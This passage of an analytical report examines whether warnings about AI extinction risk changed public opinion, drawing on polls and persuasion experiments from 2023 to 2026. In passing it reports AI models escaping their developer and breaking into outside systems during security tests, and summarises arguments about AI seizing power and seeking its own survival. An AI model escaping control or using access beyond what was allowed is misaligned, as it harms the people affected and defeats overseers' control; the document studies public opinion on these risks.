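Concern recovered by six points between March and June 2025, although none of the four warnings came out in those months and the superintelligence statement came four months later. YouGov also reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40 to 47 percent over the same period. Part of the six-point rise may be chance, since the standard error with weighting would be nearly three points if the March sample was about as large as June's. Either way, because YouGov's measure can move six points in a quarter without a famous statement,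 a rise of that size after a statement would be weak evidence that the statement caused it.

### Either side of the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities offers a closer before-and-after comparison. It polled 2,444 American adults in mid-April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities (2023) then polled another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, three and four days after the statement came out. Both samples came from the online platform Prolific. For each poll, the researchers estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then weighted those estimates by each group's share of the population.

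In both polls they asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72 to 68 percent. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24 percent.

Rethink Priorities summarized the change using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen June respondent worries more than a randomly chosen April respondent, with ties counted as half. It would be 50 percent if nothing had changed between the polls, and 100 percent if every June respondent worried more than every April respondent. Rethink Priorities estimated it at 52 percent.

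A rough version of the calculation sorts people into four levels of worry: none, a little, a fair amount, and a lot or more. The published shares imply about 27, 45, 21 and 7 percent at these levels in April, and 24, 44, 24 and 8 percent in June. If every April respondent is paired with every June respondent, the June respondent is more worried in 36.6 percent of pairs, and the two tie in 31.9 percent. Adding half of the ties, 15.9, to 36.6 gives 52.5 percent.

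Worry rose slightly, but the researchers could not rule out no change, or even a very small fall. Any rise also can't be attributed to the extinction statement alone, because other events happened in those six or seven weeks, including Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's testimony to the Senate. The June questionnaire also asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement (59 percent did), which might have influenced their answers about worry if they read it first.

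This is good evidence against a sudden rise in alarm, but three days is not long for a news story to reach people who rarely read about technology. The question was also about everyday worry over AI in general. Someone could have become convinced in May that AI might kill everyone and still have spent little time worrying about it in June.

Rethink Priorities asked about extinction in both polls, but it changed the question in between, so the results can't be compared. In April it asked how likely extinction from AI was within 10 years and within 50, and estimated that 9 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 percent within 50. In June it asked for a percentage chance by the year 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, but half of the population would give 15 percent or less, and the most common answer was around 1 percent.

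### The September 2026 warnings

The second test should be easier, because by 2026 pollsters were asking about AI frequently and the warnings were blunter than the 2023 statements.

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). According to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he wanted the companies to coordinate with one another and argued that safety decisions should not be left to them.

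Evan Hubinger's agreement carried particular weight because he leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, reported that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The headline combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline to make a prediction that neither man had made. Many people probably encountered the warnings in a similarly garbled form.

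The statements had a large enough audience that they could have raised concern about extinction. Hopkins put the number of views of Coxon's post at 104 million by the next day. Fewer Americans than that read it, since a view on X doesn't mean someone read the post, and many views came from outside the United States or from the same people viewing it repeatedly. Even so, if a warning from experts can change national opinion within weeks, this one should have.

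### The polls that followed

The first results came from a poll by Politico and the polling firm Public First, which found between 13 and 15 September that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded this up to about two-thirds and placed it "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. A single poll cannot show the change that "now" implies, and someone who sees a moderate risk is not necessarily terrified.

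Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks later on 30 September, found that a still higher share, 73 percent, were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Concern seems far higher in these polls than in polls from before the warnings. In late May and early June, 27 percent of registered voters polled by The Argument thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. At about the same time, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, a claim taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that poll, 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. Earlier in the year, 41 percent had told YouGov they were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

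Most of the jump comes from the wording of the questions. Hubinger, for example, whose estimate was a little above 10 percent, would presumably not call extinction likely and would reject the claim that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, but he would say that there was at least a moderate risk and that he was very concerned. The same belief would put him in the minority who are not alarmed in some of these polls and in the alarmed majority in others. Quinnipiac's wording is especially easy to agree with, because people had only to be concerned that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival.

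Wording matters for milder questions too. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI. The negative camp was larger in every survey, but the sizes of both camps varied a good deal, partly because many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one. Polls with different questions can therefore agree on which camp is larger and still be useless for measuring a change of a few points.

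Quinnipiac repeated one question from before the warnings. In September, 53 percent thought that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. This shows that the warnings did not worsen opinion of AI in general, but it does not settle whether concern about extinction rose, because someone can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily life.

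Opinion of AI had already been worsening for some time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reported that Americans were using AI more and liking it less. Gallup (2026), published before Coxon resigned, found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31 to 27 percent in a year, and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30. If a poll from the autumn of 2026 finds more worry than one from 2025, some of the increase may therefore reflect this earlier trend.

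The same caution applies to the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, which YouGov describes in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Concerns may well have been rising quickly, more so among Democrats than Republicans, but the rise could have begun months before anyone at Anthropic posted a statement.

The quickest British poll was YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), which asked on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published the same week, reports a rise in worry and gives the week's warnings as background. Worry about AI's impact covers much more than extinction, including jobs. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really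 don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that by early October three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of the big AI companies. Warnings from those companies' own staff could have contributed to that, but people have many other reasons to dislike large technology firms.

### A rise that probably came first

In September 2026 YouGov again asked people about AI ending the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44. If about three in ten adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly six points to the national figure (0.3 × 19 = 5.7). If concern among moderates did not change, national concern would be around 50 percent, higher than any earlier result in the series.

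The poll was probably too early for Coxon and Hubinger to have caused this. YouGov numbers its articles roughly in order of publication, and this article's number falls between those of its report on a poll of 28–31 August and its report on British opinion in the week of the warnings. The interviews were therefore most likely finished, or nearly so, by the time Coxon posted on the evening of 8 September.

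If that dating is right, the clearest rise in fear of extinction since 2023 came before the September warnings. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 came out during that rise, but the same period included more than a year of new models and political argument. The statement is an unlikely explanation because it had support on the right too, yet fear hardly rose among conservatives.

### The same question before and after

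Pollsters asked one question in similar form before and after 8 September, which was whether AI is developing too fast. In February, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults found that 63 percent thought so, according to *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026); Pew published the results in June. Around 1 June, 65 percent told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reported on 8 October that the figure was 64 percent in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

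| Pollster | When | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May – 1 June 2026 | 65% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | 64% |

After the most widely read warning of extinction yet, concern about extinction in the polls was one point lower than in June. This is the best available evidence that the September warnings did not transform American opinion within a month, but the comparison is rough because the three pollsters recruit people and word the question differently. Even the May and June readings, which the same pollster took within three weeks, differ by six points, probably in part because the wording changed. With samples of ordinary size, a real change of about five points could easily go unnoticed.

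The question is also a poor measure of fear of extinction. Two-thirds of Americans already thought that AI was moving too fast, and the question could not show whether a warning made them more worried. Someone who gave that answer in June because she was worried about her job, and in October because she had read that AI might cause human extinction, would be counted as unchanged.

Even a sharp rise in concern in September could plausibly have been caused by the series of security incidents that AI companies had reported that summer. Besides the reported escape of the two OpenAI models, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents could frighten people who had never heard of Coxon, because they involved things AI systems had already done. When the Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its 73 percent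 figure, it mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which fits the incidents at least as well as the resignation.

The incidents may also have made the warnings more persuasive, since a researcher who says his company cannot control its models is easier to believe just after one of them has broken into someone else's computers. If so, it would make little sense to divide the credit between the incidents and the warnings. A pollster could have separated their effects only by asking the same people about extinction every few days from July onwards, and even then only imperfectly, because Anthropic's disclosures ran until 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned.

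## Do people who agree treat it as a priority?

In a June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities showed Americans the extinction statement within days of its release and estimated that 59 percent of adults agreed with it, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. The poll also asked whether people supported the statement, and 58 percent did while 22 percent opposed it. Adults under 25 were the most doubtful, but a majority of every age group supported it.

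Agreeing with so vague a statement does not commit anyone to a particular policy. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed might not support measures that would give AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear weapons. It added that people could also favour such measures without thinking that AI deserves the same priority.

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up survey by Rethink Priorities, suggests that many of the people who disagreed were of this second kind. Researchers showed the statement to new participants, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31 percent who disagreed into themes. The most common objection was that other problems matter more, raised by 36 percent of those who disagreed. Another 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent wrote that AI was not a threat yet.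 Only about 7 percent of all participants disagreed and gave disbelief in extinction as a reason (0.312 × 23.4 = 7.3).

Many of the objections were to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote only that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others thought climate change more urgent. The comparison helped make the statement famous, but it also gave people who were uneasy about AI a reason to disagree. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether it made anyone less worried about AI.

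The people who answered "not yet" were judging the AI of 2023. One complained that Siri could not reliably transcribe a text message. Better products could change such a person's mind even without a signed statement.

### When people have to choose

In April 2023, 44 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and about 4 percent picked AI, while 42 percent picked nuclear war. Climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic also ranked above AI. The two results are compatible because people in YouGov's poll rated each threat separately. In that poll, 70 percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, so many people who took AI seriously would still have picked nuclear war.

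Two years later, the public still put AI well behind nuclear war and pandemics as a likely cause of extinction. In August 2025, 1,128 adults chose up to three likely causes for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nuclear war again came first with 55 percent, while 26 percent chose a pandemic and 16 percent chose AI. Signatories of the extinction statement had wanted AI treated as a priority alongside those two dangers.

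These polls rank AI against other possible causes of human extinction, but politicians care more about how it ranks against issues such as rent and hospital bills. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in the early summer of 2026, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 percent did both.

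Voters who think AI will probably cause human extinction seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue. Based on the figures above, about 7 percent of them (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5 percent of all other voters (4 out of 73). Both estimates are rough because the published shares are rounded, and there may be no difference at all.

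The poll also fits Lakshya Jain's explanation for the public's inaction better than the one based on fear of death, since a quarter of voters accepted the danger without dwelling on it. Some of the voters who called extinction unlikely may still have been in denial. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll also supports Jain's explanation. It found that people's everyday worry about AI was less closely related to whether they expected it to cause extinction than to whether they expected it to do more harm than good. Its researchers suggested that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity.

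The Argument's headline, that these voters "don't care", is too strong, because a voter whose third issue was AI would count as not caring. Far more people include AI when they can name as many issues as they like. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35 percent of 1,119 adults told AP-NORC on 8–12 October that AI was among the most important issues in their vote. AI was still far behind the economy at 85 percent, health care at 69 and the war with Iran at 64.

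That poll came a month after the September 2026 warnings, but its 35 percent can't be compared with June's 6 percent to show a rise, because the questions were so different. Not all of these people were thinking about extinction, either. In October Gallup found that 30 percent of registered voters considered data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, and in a September Quinnipiac poll 72 percent opposed having an AI data centre in their own community. Someone angry about a data centre near their home would probably name AI as an important issue too.

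AI also ranks low outside the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### Who thinks of AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, started measuring awareness of the risk from AI before any of the four warnings. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years. It counts people as aware of the risk if they list AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they list only "technology". The question is about extinction, but people have to think of AI themselves.

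Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives five readings, each from about 300 American adults recruited through Prolific, which Rethink Priorities also used. The third column compares each change with the standard error of the difference, treating the samples as random.

| Survey | Listed AI | Change since previous survey | Some events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
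| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points, 2.1 standard errors | GPT-4, pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points, 1.1 standard errors | Extinction statement, Bletchley summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points, 2.8 standard errors | Superintelligence statement, many new models |
| 2026 | 34% | +10 points, 2.7 standard errors | Security incidents of the summer |

The increase from 7 to 34 percent is much too large to be chance. But the smallest step in that increase, which could easily be chance, covers the period when the extinction statement came out. If the statement had introduced many Americans to the idea that AI could end humanity, the effect should appear in that step. A larger step covers the pause letter, along with GPT-4 and the first months of ChatGPT. The Observatory guesses that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI, what it called "the rogue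 AI summer", and the media attention they received.

Awareness also rose slightly in the year after April 2023, while concern in YouGov's polls was flat or falling. The two questions measure different things, so someone can learn that AI is a possible cause of catastrophe and still become less worried about it over time.

A sample of 300 people is large enough to detect a ten-point change but not a three-point change. It is also too small to establish the Observatory's claim that awareness is growing faster. Awareness grew by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by roughly a point a month after that, but the difference between those rates is only slightly larger than its standard error.

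The headline figure, that 34 percent of participants listed AI, is less reliable than the trend. It comes from one small online sample recruited through Prolific, whose users spend a lot of time online and may know more about AI than most Americans, so the figure for the whole public could be a good deal lower. In August 2025, only 16 percent of YouGov's respondents chose AI from a list, while four months later 24 percent of the Observatory's participants named it without a list. Part of the difference may come from the Observatory's request for three answers, which could make people think harder, whereas YouGov's respondents could stop at one.

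Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the Observatory, called the method rough and admitted that some participants had not taken the questions seriously. He thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. The measure also doesn't show how highly people prioritize AI, because it counts a person who lists AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, the same as one who lists it first.

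### A contest between messages

If extinction doesn't move people to act, other subjects might. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Participants therefore saw each message three or four times on average.

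This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, so a message scores well only if people prefer it to the others. On an ordinary scale from 1 to 10, someone who dislikes AI might give every message a 9, and the researchers would learn very little about which messages that person prefers.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest score overall. In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that it performed worst across all demographics, but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

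The same forced choices limit what the test can show. Suppose that 2 people in 100 would sign a petition on AI after seeing no message, 10 after reading about extinction, and 12 after reading about jobs. The extinction message would increase signatures fivefold but still rank below the jobs message. Everyone in the test saw at least one message, so the test can rank the themes but can't show whether any of them works.

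Trippenbach and colleagues also measured what people expected would move them to act, which may differ from what they would do. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme, jobs, might therefore lead more people to retrain than to contact Congress.

The wording of individual messages mattered too. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, participants would have picked mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so unlucky wording could also have lowered the score for extinction. Weapons of mass destruction scored better than extinction, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people shut out reminders of death. Trippenbach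 and colleagues suspect that global tensions raised the score for weapons.

The test supports a modest conclusion, that campaigners with one sentence to spend would probably do better to spend it on jobs or children.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

The political split in YouGov's polls matters for any future statement on extinction risk. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but stayed at about 44 percent among conservatives. Even if the later poll included only 300 liberals, the 19-point rise would be about five times the standard error, after allowing for weighting.

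The gap seems to be recent. In August 2023, just over two months after the extinction statement, a YouGov poll found that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Two years later, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychological research, found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI.

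Polls from 2026 show a partisan gap. Early in the year, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In September, YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, but only 29 percent of Republicans did. The poll questions differ, so they don't show exactly when the parties split, but the extinction statement clearly did not divide them when it came out.

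Part of the gap may exist because Democrats worry more about everything while a Republican is president. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans did to most of the issues in Gallup's pre-election poll. But this doesn't explain the timing well, because seven months after Donald Trump returned to office, Republicans were still at least as likely as Democrats to name AI as a cause of extinction.

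Another explanation is that liberals and conservatives trust different messengers. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first-round script, tested in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

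For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of that summer's escape at OpenAI and the related hacking. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect and concluded that its script now worked with both camps. The groups were small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison is only suggestive.

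If this holds more widely, it limits what signed statements can achieve. A consensus statement gives people a reason to worry without having to follow the technical argument, because it shows that the people who understand AI best are worried. But that works only on people who trust the signatories. Adding more professors and chief executives would do little to persuade a conservative who distrusts both. The organisers of the superintelligence statement seem to have understood this, since they recruited Steve Bannon and faith leaders, but concern among conservatives was no higher in 2026 than in 2023.

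It was no lower either. Conservatives have not turned against the idea of extinction risk the way many of them did with climate change, and 44 percent is a large minority. In the focus groups, they disliked "more regulation" but were more open to specific rules, such as government testing and mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents. A statement calling for one of those rules might win more of their support than one calling for extinction risk to be a global priority.

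### Influence without voters

The statements could influence policy even when voters give the issue low priority, because governments often act without pressure from voters. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on research by the political scientist Jason Barabas for their pessimistic view that elites settle the issues voters rank low. But the same finding gives the organisers some hope, because a statement that persuades some of those elites could matter a great deal even if voters care more about other issues, such as food prices.

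Officials who want to act would meet little public resistance. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and EconoTimes reported that they did so even if the standards slowed development. In Engagious' first round, participants backed all six proposed policies, including a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

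When few voters treat an issue as a priority, officials also risk little by doing nothing about it. Announcing a summit or a research institute annoys almost nobody, so a warning from famous scientists may be enough to persuade a minister to do it. But a minister who proposes a law that the largest technology companies oppose will face lobbying and lose donations, and can expect few votes in return. Such warnings should therefore lead mainly to speeches, meetings and new offices, and much less to binding limits on what companies may build.

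Even if AI became a higher priority for voters, that might not help the signatories much, because voters could demand action on something other than extinction risk. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm" than about AI itself threatening humans. A government that followed its voters would start with fraud, surveillance and data centres, so officials who put loss of control first would probably have got the idea from experts.

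## Does reading or hearing a warning change minds?

Several research groups have shown people a warning about AI and questioned them afterwards, and most found some rise in concern. But the largest rises come from studies without a control group, and very few of the warnings resembled a signed statement.

### News items about extinction

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports the Existential Risk Observatory's first test, run around December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions about extinction, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and then answered the same questions again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had more effect than articles.

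The researchers also asked people to list the three likeliest causes of extinction, and counted an item as effective for anyone who then added AI to the list or moved it up. By this measure, the items were effective for 40 percent of people on average, ranging from 26 to 64 percent by item. These figures overstate the effect because the researchers did not subtract the people who moved AI down. Someone answering carelessly might rank AI third and then, ten minutes later, rank it second, and the researchers would count that as an effect of the item. The average estimate is more trustworthy because accidental rises and falls roughly cancel out.

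In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. This time it also asked people how concerned they were about AI, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in concern (0–10) | Rise in estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue | 1.5 | about 8 points |
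| CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell | 1.5 | 9 points |
| CNBC on Gary Marcus's case for a six-month pause | 1.3 | 9 points |
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1.3 | 11 points |
| Time article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 1.3 | about 4 points |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton's warning | 0.9 | about 4 points |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | 0.7 | about 8 points |

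The researchers attribute the weak showing of Fox News to lower trust. Over 80 percent of the people who saw the other items had some trust in the outlets, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two Fox News items. But the items also differed in length, argument and speaker, so trust is only one possible reason. The sample matters too, because conservatives might have ranked the outlets differently. In a comment under the Existential Risk Observatory's companion post, a reader pointed out that 74 percent of users of Prolific, where the researchers recruited participants, had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

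Groups of 50 are also too small to rank the items in much detail. If the change in concern varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average for each item would have a standard error of 2/√50, or about 0.28, and the difference between two items would have a standard error of about 0.4. The gap of 0.8 between The Economist and the Fox News video might be real, but the gap of 0.2 between CNN and CNBC is too small to distinguish from chance.

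The companion post covers the pause letter's main demand, using the same round of surveys. Before seeing an item, 24 percent of people said laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. Afterwards, 39 percent did. The share who wanted the government to impose a halt if the laboratories would not act rose from 22 to 35 percent. Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest, at 54 percent, after the CNN and CNBC items, which both argued for one, but it fell after a Fox News item.

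People also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a temporary halt. The average rose by 1.5 points out of 10 after the CNN interview and Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 after the Fox News items. This rating is a closer measure of salience than a question about worry. However, it doesn't show which way people would vote, and people can easily say they will vote and then not do so.

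The 15-point rise in support for a pause is much smaller than the gap between two surveys that asked about a pause in different ways. In the same month, 69 percent of the 20,810 adults polled by YouGov (2023) supported a six-month pause, 45 points more than the Observatory's participants before they had seen anything. YouGov had just told people about the pause letter, while the Observatory let them answer "maybe", as 37 percent did. The samples also differed. Many people evidently had no settled opinion on a pause, and opinions that people have only just formed are easy to change.

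### Arguments, with something to compare them to

In 2016, long before the signed statements, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex tested whether essays about AI risk would persuade his readers. About 70 percent of them finished everything he gave them. His *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that concern rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, a much smaller rise than the Observatory measured for most of its news items. His readers may have already heard the arguments.

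AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of machine-learning researchers, later tested short written arguments on the general public. One argument, from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, has four steps: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own; they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare; the systems will be competent enough to gain power; so AI systems will mostly control the future and direct it in ways that are bad for people. A few counterarguments appeared below each argument, such as that AI may not tend to have bad goals.

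AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated again. In the first poll, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The researchers then removed the counterarguments, and in the main poll 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

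This effect is much smaller than the 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study, and it is barely distinguishable from chance. In a poll of 500 people, those shares come to about 100 rises and 75 falls. If each of these 175 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. If AI Impacts had counted only the rises, as the Observatory did with its lists, it could have reported that its arguments worked on a fifth of the public.

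AI Impacts also included a fake argument as a control. It told some people they were about to read a reason why AI might threaten humanity, then gave them a passage arguing that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. This passage ranked third from the bottom of eleven at raising estimates of the risk, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a different argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. How compelling people say an argument is is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. This also weakens the ranking of themes by Trippenbach and colleagues, who asked people which messages were most compelling.

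The AI Impacts researchers call their polls small and scrappy, and with around 45 people for each argument, they could not have detected a modest effect of any single one. Neuroscience News reported stronger evidence that warnings can have some effect. In randomised experiments on 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about such risks. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two German experiments, each with more than 850 people, that randomly assigned participants to articles about the benefits or the risks of AI in general. The framing had modest effects, but the experiments were about how people judge AI as a source of scientific information, not about extinction.

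### A Harvard audience and a group of experts

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event, but they had no control group.

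People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or severely and permanently disempower humanity, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The size of the change depended on how much people said they already knew.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
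| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for newcomers is hard to attribute to chance. All nine who changed their answer raised it, which would happen 1 time in 512 if each were equally likely to raise or lower it. The result for experts comes from only two people, and two people changing their answers at random would both lower them one time in four.

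However, people answered the familiarity question only after the event. Someone who felt that she had learned a lot that evening may have decided that she had known very little beforehand, and this alone would make newcomers seem easier to persuade. The average changes are also rough, because people chose from seven ranges, which the researchers converted to midpoints. A change from 59 to 61 percent would therefore count as a rise of 20 points.

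The audience was also unusually worried before Soares spoke, with the typical attendee putting the risk at around 50 percent, ten times the typical answer from AI researchers in 2023. Another 40 people answered the first survey but cannot be matched to the second, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk arguing that AI is dangerous may feel pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

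They also quoted the extinction statement in full and asked people whether they agreed with it. After an hour of argument, agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. The argument made people who already agreed with the statement agree more firmly. This doesn't test the effect of the statement itself, because the audience saw it only as a survey question.

The one study of professionals did have a comparison group. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four passages to read: Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what people want, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic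 account of the near future, or a Wired article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements from 1 to 5 before and after the reading, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change could have been due to chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the Wired article produced similar reactions. Field concludes that experts hold robust worldviews that a short text cannot shift, and some of their comments support this. One participant complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, which "anyone with a scientific brain" knows not to do.

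But the study was too small to tell stubborn experts from moderately persuadable ones. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of 1.19 × √(2/22), or about 0.36. A passage would have to shift the average by around 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. For comparison, the gap between academics and AI safety researchers on that statement was 1.7. Comparing each person's answers before and after is somewhat more precise, but it could still have missed a real shift of a quarter of a point.

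Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. Of the experts, 63 percent knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. He suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. The causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading Russell should shift opinion somewhat, although people can't learn much from five minutes with an excerpt.

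### Does it matter who signs?

The most useful experiment would show the extinction statement to one group with its famous signatories and to another without them. Nobody appears to have published one, so the available evidence comes from research on related questions.

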